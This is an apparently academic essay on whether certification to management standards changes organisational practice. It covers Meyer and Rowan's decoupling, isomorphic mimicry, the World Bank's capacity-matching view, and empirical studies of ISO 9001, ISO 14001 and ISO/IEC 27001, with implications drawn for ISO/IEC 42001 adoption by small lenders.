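Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt formal structures partly because society regards them as proper, and not only to coordinate complicated activities. They wanted to explain why organisations have so many offices, programmes and procedures that seem to have little to do with the daily work. Coordination was the usual explanation, but earlier researchers had kept finding broken rules, decisions that nobody carried out and evaluations too vague to guide anyone. Meyer and Rowan call the beliefs behind such structures "myths", meaning that people take the value of a practice for granted, apart from any evidence that it works.

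Their argument has several steps, and the standard for AI management fits them rather well.

1. A practice comes to be the accepted sign of a responsible organisation. Meyer and Rowan mention safety departments, personnel offices and No Smoking signs.
2. Organisations adopt the practice because those without it look negligent. Adopters gain legitimacy, and with it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the practice makes their work any better.
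3. The practice gets in the way. Official rules are general and work is particular, so a rule that suits most cases will be silly in some, and following it costs time.
4. The organisation looks for a way out. It could refuse the practice, cut itself off from outsiders, admit that the practice does not fit, or promise to reform. Each of these threatens the legitimacy it was after.
5. So it keeps the structure and lets the work go its own way. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling.
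6. To keep the arrangement stable, everyone avoids looking too closely. Managers trust professionals to get on with things, goals become vague, and data on performance become scarce. Inspection turns into a ceremony.

In the last step, outsiders such as boards, government agencies and accrediting bodies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because this is easier and more predictable than finding out what happens in practice. An investor who asked the lender for a certificate may accept it without checking further.

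Some documents are useful because nobody reads them until something goes wrong. Meyer and Rowan describe economic forecasts that perhaps no one in the company understands or believes, but that managers can use after a plan fails to show that they decided prudently. The lender's list of 40 general AI risks, nearly all rated "medium", protects no borrower, but the director would be able to produce it after a scandal to show that the lender acted prudently.

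Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that decoupling will vary with how easily others can judge an organisation's output. Producers whose output is easy to judge have to keep their structures close to the work, while organisations whose output is hard to judge depend on others' confidence in them. Meyer and Rowan observe that customers can inspect a car and reject it, but a court or a customer cannot discredit a high school graduate so easily. Both conditions can apply to one lender. It sees its defaults within months and will watch them with or without a certificate. It never learns which applicants it wrongly refused, so one would expect its files to differ from its practice on refusals. Cihon's theory says that somebody must enforce the standard in such cases. The two accounts agree on the danger but disagree about whether the enforcers will check what the lender does.

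Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith in decoupled organisations is real, and that committed people work things out informally behind the official front, so their argument is not an accusation of fraud. A loan officer who ignores an absurd score and lends to a trader she has known for ten years breaks the written procedure but prevents the harm it was written to avoid. An organisation can therefore comply only on paper and still control the hazard well. Meyer and Rowan leave open whether decoupling is good or bad for society overall. Their article is theoretical, with illustrations, propositions and suggestions for experiments, so we can use it to decide what to look for but not to estimate how often decoupling happens.

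Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, extended the argument to auditors in his 1997 book *The Audit Society*. Auditors cannot redo an organisation's work to see if it was right, so they check its systems of control, and the organisation learns to build systems that they can check. In an audit against ISO/IEC 42001, for example, the auditor checks whether the lender compares the model's errors with the limit it has set and acts on the result. Power thought that audits could fail by leaving the work unchanged, which is decoupling again, or by taking it over, so that people spend their time on whatever the auditor can see. The second failure might be worse for a firm with 30 staff, because the one manager who understands the scoring model could end up keeping minutes and registers instead of telephoning the people it refused.

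Olivier Boiral, a management researcher in Quebec, studied how people in certified organisations responded to ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. His 2003 article *ISO 9000: Outside the Iron Cage* distinguishes enthusiasts, dissidents, and those who complied only outwardly. Decoupling therefore need not affect a whole organisation, since the same manual may change how one employee works while her colleague merely signs it.

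For countries, the best-known version of the argument is in *Looking Like a State*, a 2013 article by the development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews. They wanted to know why some governments go through decades of reform without getting better at carrying out policy. One of their answers is isomorphic mimicry, a term borrowed from biology, where a harmless species may gain protection by resembling a dangerous one. Donors and international bodies can easily see whether an agency exists but find it hard to tell whether it works. A government that passes the model law and opens the recommended office therefore collects much of the reward, and the donor can report a success. After that, hardly anyone has a reason to build the ability the office was supposed to have, and the next reform starts from the same place.

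Their other answer is premature load bearing, which means giving an institution tasks before it has the strength to carry them out. This damages the institution as well as delaying its work. An agency that must enforce rules far beyond its means will enforce them inconsistently or sell exemptions. Its staff and the firms they inspect learn not to take written rules seriously, which makes the next rule harder to introduce, even a modest one that the agency could have enforced.

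A country that required its ministries' suppliers to hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before it had any auditors would run this risk. To avoid buying only from foreign firms, its officials could waive the rule or accept certificates from unqualified issuers. The country would still look well governed on a list of AI policies.

Many lower-income countries have set strict limits on air pollution that they cannot enforce, according to *Making Standards a Springboard for Development, Rather Than a Straitjacket*, the closing part of the same World Bank report. The World Bank adds that governments sometimes copy a high social or environmental standard as "virtue signaling". This supports the claim about form without function, although strict limits can also express a sincere hope, and a government may want them in place for when it can afford inspectors.

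Decoupling and mimicry produce the same paperwork but have different consequences. Meyer and Rowan's hospitals and schools could do their work, and kept the official rules separate from it partly so that they could do it. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews write about organisations that cannot do the work. A bank with its own statisticians may still keep its borrowers safe if its AI policy is dull and copied, but the same policy at the lender with no statistician may not reflect any actual practice. The paperwork view is therefore more worrying for low-capacity adopters than for the organisations that inspired it.

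Defenders of the know-how view can reply that formal compliance sometimes leads to real changes in practice. If the director names someone as responsible for the scoring model just to fill in a box, that person might start to feel responsible and ask the vendor awkward questions. Meyer and Rowan allow for something like this, since they think public displays of commitment bind people to make things work. But this does not establish how often such changes happen, and the documents cannot establish it either, because a sceptic will read a full set of records as proof only of diligent record-keeping. The paperwork view is worth holding only if its holders will accept some evidence against it, and the obvious candidates are observed changes in daily work and a fall in harm.

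### Matching the demand to the adopter

Both arguments treat the standard as fixed and address what adopters do with it. The World Bank asks instead what a country should demand, of whom, and when. Its answer is "Ambition must match capacity." Ambition here means how strict a standard is and how many areas it covers. Capacity means firms' ability to comply and, where the standard is mandatory, the government's ability to enforce it.

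If the state sets a mandatory standard too low, people get worse food, schools and air than they could have had. If it sets the standard too high, prices rise, some firms close, and others go underground and meet no standard. The World Bank gives the example of dairy rules so strict that only large industrial producers can afford to follow them.

A stricter rule can do less good than a simpler one if fewer lenders can follow it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 100 lenders use models that each turn away 50 reliable borrowers a month, or 5,000 in all. A demanding rule would prevent 80 percent of these refusals at any lender that followed it, but only ten lenders can, so it prevents 10 × 40 = 400. A simpler rule prevents only 30 percent, but 60 lenders can follow it, so it prevents 60 × 15 = 900. If the ten strongest lenders follow the demanding rule and the other 50 follow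 the simpler one, the total is 400 + 750 = 1,150. Training 20 of those 50 to meet the demanding rule raises it to 1,200 + 450 = 1,650. These totals assume that lenders who claim to comply really do, and if half of them comply only on paper, half the benefit is lost.

The World Bank turns this into a sequence for countries called "adapt, align, author." Countries with weak firms and institutions may adapt international standards to local conditions. As their capacity grows, they should align by using international standards unchanged at home. At every stage they should help author international standards in areas where they have expertise, and do more of this as they grow richer. A country can be at different stages in different subjects. Ethiopia is authoring standards for teff, its native grain, while adapting others, and India is helping to lead international work on low-voltage electricity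 while adapting standards for fuel efficiency.

The sequence leaves limited room for adapting a standard. Adapting is mostly for mandatory rules in the home market, because foreign buyers will not relax their requirements for a poor supplier. It is also a last resort, for when firms cannot yet become capable enough to meet the original. Local industry may capture the process and weaken the standard, and a weak standard is hard to reverse.

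It is not obvious what adapting ISO/IEC 42001 would mean, because the standard already lets each adopter set its own targets and vary its paperwork with its size. This flexibility may not suit weak adopters, because choosing a sensible limit takes more skill than obeying one. The World Bank compares two ways of reducing car emissions. A government can limit emissions and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit, or it can require every car to have a catalytic converter. The limit leaves more room for invention, but someone has to measure the exhaust of many cars. Where enforcement is difficult, the World Bank thinks the converter may be more practical, because an inspector only has to check that it is there. For small lenders, the equivalent might be a rule that a person reads the file before any application is refused. So a standard that suits weak adopters may need to be more specific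 as well as less demanding.

The World Bank also wants standards bodies to write more standards in tiers. A tiered standard either sets several levels of strictness or divides the work into modules that build on one another, with the full international standard at the top. All levels use the same terms, so a firm can move up without starting again, and a firm that meets a higher level also meets those below. The European Union tightened its limits on vehicle emissions in this way over three decades, and China and India followed. Kenya has simplified requirements for farmers working towards GLOBALG.A.P., a private standard for good farming practice, and Rwanda has a programme that moves small firms up in steps.

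ISO 50005 is a closer precedent for management systems. It guides organisations, small ones in particular, through introducing energy management in phases. Under a similar guide for AI, the lender might begin by listing its AI systems and naming someone with the authority to switch each one off. It could then count errors by type of customer, and carry out the full risk and impact assessments later. The World Bank advises keeping the number of tiers small and suggests that it may be better to use them as guidance than to issue certificates for each. A certificate for the lowest tier would give firms that comply only on paper an easier target.

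Whatever the level, someone has to be able to check that a standard is being met. The World Bank calls the system for doing this quality infrastructure, which consists of standards, measurement, conformity assessment (testing, inspection and certification) and accreditation. The CEN-CENELEC interview gives the example of aflatoxin, a poison from mould that can get into milk. A limit on it is useless in a country where no laboratory can test for it. The interview also lists as a common misconception the idea that adopting standards creates trust by itself. Without working quality infrastructure, it says, many standards "remain words on paper", which is close to what Meyer and Rowan would have expected.

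Poor countries often put several of these functions into one institution because they can't afford separate ones. In 94 percent of low-income countries, the national standards body also takes part in testing or certification. In lower-middle-income countries, this work can bring in nearly 40 percent of the body's revenue. A body has a reason to recommend more certificates than the country needs if it promotes a standard, helps decide whether to make it compulsory and earns fees from certifying against it. The World Bank's most serious objection is to institutions that both certify and accredit, since they judge their own competitors. It recommends starting with public testing, moving to private testing later, and sharing expensive facilities with neighbouring countries. Auditors are also scarce, but some can work remotely.

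Weak adopters could get help from big firms that train their suppliers, governments that pay part of the cost of certification, and professional bodies that teach. The World Bank would begin with medium-sized firms that are nearly ready, because most firms are too small to justify the fixed cost. This is sensible advice for a ministry with a small budget, but it would leave the weakest adopters, whom this view seems meant to help, until last.

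The World Bank's favourite example of this approach is South Korea. In 1961 Korea passed laws on measurement and industrial standards and introduced the KS mark for products that met them. A year later it tied export permission to inspection, and the government favoured products with the mark in its own purchases. It then spent decades building up its laboratories and measurement system, with help from Germany and the United States, and went from adopting other countries' standards to writing them. Firms had a reason to comply, somebody who could check, and a government that kept up the effort. But Korea was also doing many other things to industrialise, so no one can tell how much the KS mark contributed. The World Bank acknowledges that standards achieve little where the economy is unstable or violence is widespread. Asked what had surprised them, the researchers mentioned how thin the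 evidence on standards is.

The World Bank departs from its own rule that ambition must match capacity when it comes to AI. It asks for mandatory testing and certification of AI in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and medical diagnosis before whole populations use it, because harm may become irreversible before anyone has proved it. By that rule, most low-income countries are not ready to require such tests. The two positions are partly compatible, because the World Bank also says that a country needs access to quality infrastructure but need not have it on its own soil. An exporter can send a sample of its product to a foreign laboratory. Sending a credit model is less useful, because testing whether it treats market traders fairly requires records of those traders, which the foreign laboratory does not have.

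The know-how side has accepted much of this. ISO's *World Development Report 2025 Roundtable* (2026) is a brief on a meeting that ISO and the World Bank held in Geneva in January 2026. Participants described standards as infrastructure that supports productivity, safety and the spread of innovation, including in small firms. The brief also calls capacity "the critical enabler" and lists progressive pathways for firms and countries among the priorities. It does not address what would happen to a standard in a country that adopts it before having that capacity.

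The matching view can explain any outcome after the fact. If a certified clinic becomes safer, supporters can say that the standard's demands matched its capacity, and they can blame a mismatch if it doesn't. Testing the view requires measuring capacity before adoption and predicting which organisations will succeed. The view then implies at least two predictions that could prove wrong. The same standard should change practice in organisations that get lasting help but change little in similar organisations that don't. And if an outsider supplies the missing skill, the routines should lapse when the outsider leaves, unless someone inside has learned them.

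### Where the views part

Several kinds of evidence that people often cite do not distinguish between the three views. All three are consistent with growth in the number of certificates and with certified firms selling more, since a buyer who pays extra for a certificate may never learn whether it is deserved. A firm's own opinion of its management system is not much better evidence, because firms that gained a lot and firms that are keeping up appearances would both call the system useful.

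The three views differ on what an unannounced visitor would see, whether measured harm changes, and what remains of the new practices a few years later. They also differ on which firms should change most. If standards transfer know-how, the firms that knew least should gain most. If standards produce only paperwork, weak firms should gain least, because they lack the capacity to do what the documents describe. On the matching view, the weakest firms should gain only with help, and more from modest demands than from ambitious ones.

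| Point of dispute | Know-how | Paperwork | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do certified firms work differently? | Yes, and the change is largest in firms that started furthest behind | The files change, and daily work mostly does not | Yes, where the demands fit and help lasts |
| Do hazards fall? | Yes, as routines take hold | Rarely, except where the harm already costs the firm money | Where someone can measure the hazard and act on it |
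| Can auditors tell? | Usually, over repeated visits | Seldom, since they check systems and the client pays | If they are competent, independent and able to test results |
| What holds weak adopters back? | They don't know good practice, or no buyer asks for it | Looking responsible is enough to get the reward | Knowledge, money or demand, depending on the adopter |
| Is AI a like case? | Yes, because the management routines are much the same | Yes, and a worse one, because the harm is harder to see | Only in part, because tests need local data and helpers are scarcer |

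## Whether certified firms work differently: ISO 9001 and ISO 14001

The know-how, paperwork and matching views differ on what happens inside a firm after certification. Researchers have been able to study this for decades with ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and ISO 14001, its environmental counterpart. Older work often refers to "ISO 9000 registration", which means certification to ISO 9001 or to one of two narrower versions, ISO 9002 and ISO 9003, since merged into ISO 9001.

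Most of this research measures financial performance. *The Effects of Adopting International Standards on Firms' Performance* (World Bank, 2025) reviews 28 quantitative studies, 17 of them on low- or middle-income countries. All 12 studies of sales found gains, as did 13 of the 16 studies of profit and seven of the nine on productivity. The reviewers found no randomised trials or other experiments that could rule out a selection effect. They also warn that favourable results may have been more likely to be published.

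### How a selection effect can pass for an improvement

Suppose a town has 100 workshops that make metal fittings (the figures are invented). In the 20 well-run workshops, 2 percent of parts are defective. In the other 80, 6 percent are. Fifteen of the well-run workshops get an ISO 9001 certificate, which is easy for them because they already keep good records. Five of the other workshops get one too. None of the workshops changes how it works.

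The average defect rate is (15 × 2 + 5 × 6) / 20 = 3 percent among the 20 certified workshops and (5 × 2 + 75 × 6) / 80 = 5.75 percent among the 80 uncertified ones. A researcher who visits the town afterwards will find that certified workshops have about half the defect rate of uncertified ones, and may well credit the certificate for the difference.

The researcher could catch the mistake by checking figures from the year before, when the same 20 workshops also averaged 3 percent. But comparing only the certified workshops before and after can also mislead. If a local supplier starts selling better steel and every workshop's defect rate falls by one point, the certified average drops from 3 to 2 percent, and the certificate seems to have removed a third of the defects. The researcher has to subtract the change in the uncertified workshops, whose average also fell by one point, from 5.75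 to 4.75 percent. The result is zero, which is correct because the certificate had no effect. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Comparing certified and uncertified workshops with identical past records can still mislead, because their owners may have different plans. An owner who has decided to expand may get a certificate so that she can bid for larger contracts. Her sales would probably have grown faster than the other workshop's even without it, and the past figures would not have revealed this. Offering help with certification by lottery would solve the problem, because the draw would be unrelated to owners' plans.

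Selection can also hide a real improvement. Nemati (2019), writing about ISO 14001 and pollution in the United States, points out that heavily polluting plants may seek certification to reduce public pressure and inspections. Certified plants could then look dirty even if the standard had made them somewhat cleaner. Plants that pollute little may have few reductions left to make, so the standard might not reduce their pollution.

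### Firms before and after their first certificate

Heras, Dick and Casadesús (2002), in *ISO 9000 registration's impact on sales and profitability*, used a commercial database to draw random samples of 400 certified and 400 uncertified firms in the Basque Country in northern Spain. They collected the firms' annual accounts for 1994 to 1998 and confirmed with the certifiers when each certified firm received its first certificate.

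In a simple comparison, certified firms did better than the others. Their sales grew by 65 percent over the period, compared with 46 percent for uncertified firms. Their return on assets (profit before interest and tax as a share of everything the firm owns) averaged 8.4 percent, compared with 6.6 percent.

They then split the certified sample, year by year, into firms that already had their certificate and firms that would get one later. The firms without a certificate yet did at least as well, with sales growth of 74 percent against 68 percent and an average return on assets of 8.4 percent against 8.2 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Like the invented workshops, the certified Basque firms were already doing better than their neighbours before they were certified.

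Heras and colleagues also aligned the firms by the year of their first certificate and calculated how much higher their return on assets was than that of uncertified firms.

| Years from first certificate | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead over uncertified firms (%) | 14 | 31 | 37 | 34 | 22 | 27 | 27 | 30 | 27 |

The lead averaged 31 percent in the three years before certification and 28 percent in the three years after. Firms may start to work differently while they prepare for certification, which could explain a lead in the year or so before the audit. But preparation probably doesn't explain why the lead was already 31 percent four years before, since few firms are likely to spend that long preparing. The figures for the earliest and latest years are less reliable because they come from only 73 and 52 firms.

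Heras and colleagues suggest three reasons why better firms choose certification. Profitable firms can more easily afford it. Larger firms, which were more common among the certified, are likely to have their own quality specialists and need fewer consultants. Firms that compete abroad may already have had good quality management, so the certificate only recognised it.

If the last reason is right, the study is a poor test of what a weak firm could learn, because these firms had little left to learn. It does much more to undermine the usual evidence for certification. Lloyd's Register, which sells certification, found in a 1996 survey that certified companies had much better growth and profits than their industries' averages. Heras and colleagues found a similar advantage in a simple comparison, but it disappeared once they took account of when firms were certified. By their count, 16 of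 the 17 earlier studies they summarised used a design that cannot show whether certification improves performance or better-performing firms are more likely to get certified.

The exception was a Danish study of 800 companies by Häversjö, published in 2000. The companies' return on capital was no better after certification than before, but their sales grew faster than those of uncertified firms for four years. Certification could have brought in orders without lowering costs.

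At least one study that followed firms over time found larger effects. *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States* (Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch, 2005) tracked all certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets from 1987 to 1997. According to the World Bank's summary, their return on assets and on sales improved abnormally, typically within two years of certification, and the gains lasted for up to five years.

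Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Benner and Veloso (2008), also in the World Bank's review, found that firms that adopted ISO 9000 early gained more than those that adopted it late. Heras and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their Basque data but thought the evidence weak. A certificate distinguishes its holder only while few competitors have one. But a fading gain does not prove that the certificate was only a signal. If firms learned from ISO 9000 to waste less material, the savings would also stop raising profits once every competitor had learned to do the same and cut prices.

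Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied outcomes for employees as well as for the business. They matched California firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not, nearly 1,000 in all, and compared how the two groups developed. This is the strongest design among the studies described here.

Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among surviving firms, employment grew about 10 percentage points more in adopters than in the matched firms. Adopters' total payroll rose 17.7 percent relative to the matched firms, and their average annual earnings rose 7.5 percent. The payroll gap widened from 14 percent in the first years to 36 percent nearly a decade later, and small firms benefited disproportionately. Injury rates fell slightly among adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. The World Bank adds that adopters already had above-average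 productivity before adopting the standard, so its reviewers did not count the study as evidence of a productivity gain.

Selection may partly explain the survival result. An owner who expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for an audit, and past accounts may not reveal that expectation. The rise in earnings is more interesting because a certificate that brings in orders would create jobs but would not obviously raise pay per person. Levine and Toffel attribute the rise to training, greater employee involvement and the standard's requirement of continual improvement. Overtime could also explain it, since a busier factory pays more per person per year.

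Injuries are the only hazard the study covers. ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a slight fall in the injury rate is perhaps the most to expect. If most of the injuries avoided were minor, the rate would fall but injury costs would barely change.

### Real and symbolic adoption

All these comparisons treat certification as a yes-or-no fact, but Ferron Vilchez (2016) stresses that managers can adopt a standard symbolically. An average over all certified firms therefore mixes those that use the management system with those that have it only on paper.

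Some researchers have compared firms by their reasons for getting certified. Heras and colleagues describe a 1994 review of 28 surveys in which companies that cited pressure from customers were less likely to report improvements than those that gave other reasons. A study of 272 Australian firms reached a similar conclusion, and one of 192 Dutch firms found financial benefits only where the firm had its own internal reasons for certification. But a study of 1,000 firms in Australia and New Zealand found that a firm's commitment to quality did not affect the link between certification and performance. Most of this work also relies on managers' own reports, and managers who chose a system freely have a reason to speak well of it.

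Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) studied how closely certified firms in China followed the requirements. They found that firms chose their level of compliance strategically, based on what their customers preferred, whether those customers monitored them, and what penalties they expected customers to impose. All of them were certified, so companies with widely varying levels of compliance had evidently passed their audits.

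Pressure from customers leads to shallow adoption in the surveys but better compliance in China, probably because customers ask for different things. If a customer only wants to see the certificate, the supplier has a reason to get one as cheaply as possible. The supplier has a reason to run the system when the customer visits the factory, rejects bad batches and might cancel the contract. The invented lender's investor could likewise ask for a certificate and file it, or ask every quarter for the number of refusals by type of customer.

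For ISO 14001, Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested whether plants that implement the standard more thoroughly pollute less. Across the whole sample, the environmental performance of certified and uncertified plants did not differ significantly. Only certified plants that implemented the standard well performed better than uncertified ones. Ferron Vilchez describes the weak implementers as firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems. A buyer who used the certificate to find cleaner suppliers would often have chosen wrongly.

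A study can find no average difference even when certification has a real effect on a minority of plants. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 30 of 100 certified plants run the system seriously and cut their pollution by 20 percent, while the other 70 change nothing. The average cut is 6 percent. Pollution rises and falls with production from year to year, so a researcher with a modest sample could easily miss that change. The standard would still have done some good, even though the paperwork view would be right about most of these plants.

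Selection is a problem here too, because firms also choose how seriously to take a standard. Managers who spend time and money on an environmental system may already have cared about pollution, and might have cut it without ISO 14001. Even if the standard did help, the result is discouraging for low-capacity adopters, because implementing it well takes time and money.

### Firms in poorer countries

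Most studies of low- and middle-income countries report sales, exports or productivity. A certificate that only signals quality to buyers can raise even measured productivity, because firm surveys usually record output in money. For example, suppose a factory's ten workers make 10,000 shirts a year that sell for $5 each, or $5,000 per worker. If the factory gets a certificate and a foreign buyer who now trusts it pays $6 a shirt, sales per worker rise by 20 percent, although everyone sews exactly as before.

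Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen (2013), in *The Impact of International Standards Certification on the Performance of Firms*, found that certification raised both productivity and sales among manufacturers in 59 low-income, middle-income and formerly planned economies. The effects were larger where the institutions that support markets are weak. They think that both efficiency and the signal that certification sends to buyers play a part, and that the largest gain comes directly from higher productivity. The result on institutions also fits the signaling explanation, since a buyer who can't rely on the local courts has more use for a certificate.

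Goedhuys and Mohnen (2016), in *Management standard certification and firm productivity*, report productivity gains from certification for manufacturing and service firms in 55 African countries. The World Bank puts labour productivity 75 percent higher in manufacturing and 50 percent higher in services. A management system alone is unlikely to explain differences this large. Goedhuys and Mohnen also find that larger, older and technically more advanced firms, and firms that do business abroad, are more likely to be certified, so some of the gap probably existed before certification.

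The World Bank's review covers single-country studies with more modest results: Gallego and Gutiérrez (2017) on Colombia, Trifković (2017) and Calza and Goedhuys (2021) on Vietnam, and Blyde (2025) on Ecuador.

| Study | Firms and standard | Kind of measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego and Gutiérrez | Colombian manufacturers, ISO 9001 | Productivity and pay | Labour productivity up 12 percent, wages up about 8 percent |
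| Trifković | Small and medium Vietnamese firms, ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 | Employment practice | Share of employees with formal contracts up 25 percent |
| Calza and Goedhuys | Micro, small and medium Vietnamese manufacturers, various certificates | Sales | Sales growth up 33 percent with an international certificate, 22 percent with a domestic one |
| Blyde | Ecuadorian firms, ISO 14001 | Exports | Firms more likely to start exporting the next year, with no evidence of an effect on the amount or growth of exports |

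In the Colombian study, certification's effect on wages was stronger in firms that relied more on permanent workers, and was not statistically significant in firms with a higher proportion of temporary workers. A certificate should bring in orders for both kinds of firm, but training is useful mainly where the people who received it stay. This suggests that at least some certified firms taught their staff something, although permanent workers may simply be better placed to claim a share of higher profits.

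Trifković comes closest to measuring what a firm does. In the raw figures, formal contracts and social insurance were three times as likely in certified firms as in uncertified ones. Trifković attributes a gap of only 25 percent to certification, which suggests that many certified firms already treated their workers better. A formal contract is a real change for the worker who gets one, but ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 are about product quality and the environment, and the study cannot establish that the firms made better goods or polluted less.

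The other Vietnamese result doesn't fit well with the explanation in the CEN-CENELEC interview, that certificates work as a signal to foreign buyers. A domestic certificate means little to a buyer abroad, yet it brought two-thirds of the gain. Perhaps local customers value certificates too, or perhaps growing firms are the ones that apply. The signal explanation fits Ecuador better, where an ISO 14001 certificate seems to help firms start exporting but not export more once they have started.

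Results on profit are more mixed. Kusumah and Fabianto (2018), also cited in the World Bank's review, found no significant short-term effect of ISO 9000 on the profits of Indonesian firms. Efficiency improved gradually in firms that followed the requirements consistently, which fits the studies of real and symbolic adoption.

The World Bank's finding that certification adds most to sales in low- and middle-income countries rests on the sales premium, which is how much more certified firms sell than uncertified ones. *Leveraging Standards for Development Outcomes*, a chapter of the Bank's 2025 report on standards, uses survey data to calculate the premium for four country income groups. It adjusts for number of employees, capital per worker and sector, but does not compare a firm's sales before and after certification.

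A premium of this sort can be larger in poorer countries even if certificates do nothing anywhere, because certificates are rarer and harder to get there, so the firms that have them are more exceptional. In the invented town, suppose that the 20 well-run workshops each sell $200,000 worth of goods a year and the other 80 each sell $100,000, with the same number of staff. The 20 certified workshops, 15 well-run and five ordinary, average $175,000 and the uncertified ones about $106,000, a premium of 65 percent. In a second, richer town with the same mix of workshops, certification is easier, and all 20 well-run workshops and 20 ordinary ones have it. They average $150,000 against $100,000 for the rest, a premium of 50 percent.

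In the same World Bank data, certification is more common in richer countries and among larger firms, so this distortion could occur. The World Bank acknowledges that better-performing firms are more likely to adopt standards, and that few studies directly measure the quality of what firms make.

According to the World Bank, stricter technical regulations in Chile raised efficiency and quality mainly because low-quality firms lost market share to better ones, rather than because firms in general improved. Those regulations were mandatory and ISO 9001 is voluntary, but buyers who insist on certificates could have a similar effect. Customers would get better products, but the weakest firms, which the know-how view expects to learn the most, would lose business.

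### Documents, routines and how long they last

Certified firms almost certainly pass the first test of transfer, because a firm can hardly get a certificate without the documents the auditor asks for. A certificate alone is a weak guide to the second test, whether people carry out the routines. Some firms do seem to work differently, since the Colombian and Californian wage results are hard to explain entirely by the certificate's value as a signal. But none of these studies included direct observation of factory work, and the Chinese firms that cut corners were also certified. The evidence suggests that practice changes in a minority of certified firms, or in a majority where customers check, but it is too limited to estimate the size of either group.

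The evidence is even thinner for firms with little technical capacity. Levine and Toffel found that small firms benefited disproportionately, as the know-how view predicts, but small Californian manufacturers have access to consultants, trained workers and demanding customers that low-capacity adopters may lack. Goedhuys and Sleuwaegen's finding of larger effects under weak institutions also seems to support that view, but countries with weak institutions can have strong firms, and in Africa those are the firms that tend to get certified. The small firms in Vietnam are probably the closest match for a low-capacity adopter, but the studies of them measured contracts and sales, not working practices.

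Transfer also requires that the change lasts, and few researchers go back to check. In *Has ISO 9000 lost some of its lustre?*, Casadesús and Karapetrovic (2005) surveyed certified companies twice, four years apart, with the second survey in July 2002. They concluded that ISO 9000 provides limited concrete benefits over time. Most of the companies still held certificates to the 1994 edition, so the result may not apply to later ones. The cost of maintaining the system also fell substantially between the surveys. The routines may have taken less effort once staff had learned them well, or staff may have stopped doing the parts that nobody checked.

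## Whether certification prevents security breaches: ISO/IEC 27001

Of the older standards, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security is the most similar to ISO/IEC 42001. It has the same clauses, an annex of controls to choose from and a Statement of Applicability, and it does not set a required level of security. Security threats also keep changing. A dairy that has learned the right temperature for its milk can use it for decades, but a safe computer network may become open to intruders within a month because somebody has found a new flaw in its software.

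Researchers can also, in principle, count security breaches. If certification changes practice, certified organisations should suffer fewer breaches than they would have without it.

### What researchers have measured

Very few studies have checked whether ISO/IEC 27001 certification prevents security breaches. Culot, Nassimbeni and colleagues (2021), in *The ISO/IEC 27001 information security management standard*, reviewed 96 publications that had appeared by November 2020. Only 26 percent of the journal articles mentioned any outcome of certification, and about half of those had empirical evidence. Of the three articles that concentrated on the standard's impact, two studied share prices and the third made a conceptual argument about firms that cooperate with their competitors. Other articles that credited the standard with preventing risks relied on case studies, expert opinion or reasoning.

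Most studies that quantify the effects of certification measure financial outcomes. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen (2026) summarise them in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* and call the findings mixed. Hsu, Wang and Lu (2016) compared 25 certified firms in Europe and the United States with uncertified firms in the same sectors and found no benefit in their stock market performance. Deane and colleagues (2019), who wrote one of the two share-price studies in the 2021 review, looked at 111 certification announcements and found that investors reacted favourably. Reviewers disagree about the older of the two, a study of 32 American companies. Culot and colleagues list it as evidence of higher market value, while Özmen and colleagues describe it as finding no significant effect.

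The most favourable results come from a 2022 study by Podrecca and co-authors, which also forms a chapter of Podrecca's doctoral thesis, *ISO/IEC 27001* (2023). It was an event study of 143 companies listed in the United States, comparing each firm's results around the time of certification with those expected without it. Profitability and labour productivity improved, as did sales, particularly in international firms. As with ISO 9001, though, a certificate can win contracts without any change in practice. A rise in the share price is even weaker evidence of such a change, since investors cannot inspect the company's network.

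Two more recent studies deal with breaches. Garg and colleagues (2025) found that certification does not entirely prevent share-price crashes after breaches at American listed firms, but may soften the market's reaction. Because they studied what happens after a breach, their findings can't show whether certification prevents breaches.

Mirtsch (2023) surveyed German firms and compared those that held a certificate with those that applied the standard without one. Certified firms had experienced fewer breaches. This comparison is better than most because both groups had chosen the standard, but that also makes it less useful for judging the standard itself. If both groups ran similar management systems, the difference would reflect the audit, or whatever led some firms to pay for one. The survey also relied on firms to report their own breaches.

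Certified firms probably differed a lot from uncertified ones before they were certified. Özmen and colleagues cite estimates that certification takes six to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. Firms that already have good security pay less because they have less to change. Even among 97 very large technology firms in Finland, only 35 were certified. An earlier German study found that certified firms were over three times the size of uncertified ones.

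Mirtsch, Pohlisch and Blind (2025) studied the spread of ISO/IEC 27001 across 128 countries between 2006 and 2017. Their results suggest that organisations use the certificate as a signal, especially where regulation is less strict. This is consistent with the larger gains from other certificates in countries with weak institutions.

### Why breach counts mislead

Breach records include only the breaches that someone noticed and reported. A management system is supposed to prevent breaches, which would lower the recorded number, and to help people notice a larger share of those that occur, which would raise it.

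Suppose a group of clinics suffers 20 intrusions a year and notices two of them. It adopts the standard, replaces its oldest software and assigns an employee to read the access logs. Intrusions fall to eight, of which she notices six. The real number has fallen by 60 percent, but the recorded number has tripled. Then she leaves, nobody takes over the logs, and the software ages. Intrusions climb back to 20, and the clinics notice two. Anyone reading the annual reports would conclude that security got worse after certification and has since recovered.

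If certification triples the share of breaches that an organisation notices, the number it records will fall only if the actual number falls by more than two-thirds. The German result may therefore understate the benefit of certification if certified firms look harder for breaches, but it may overstate the benefit if firms are slower to admit a breach when they have a certificate to protect.

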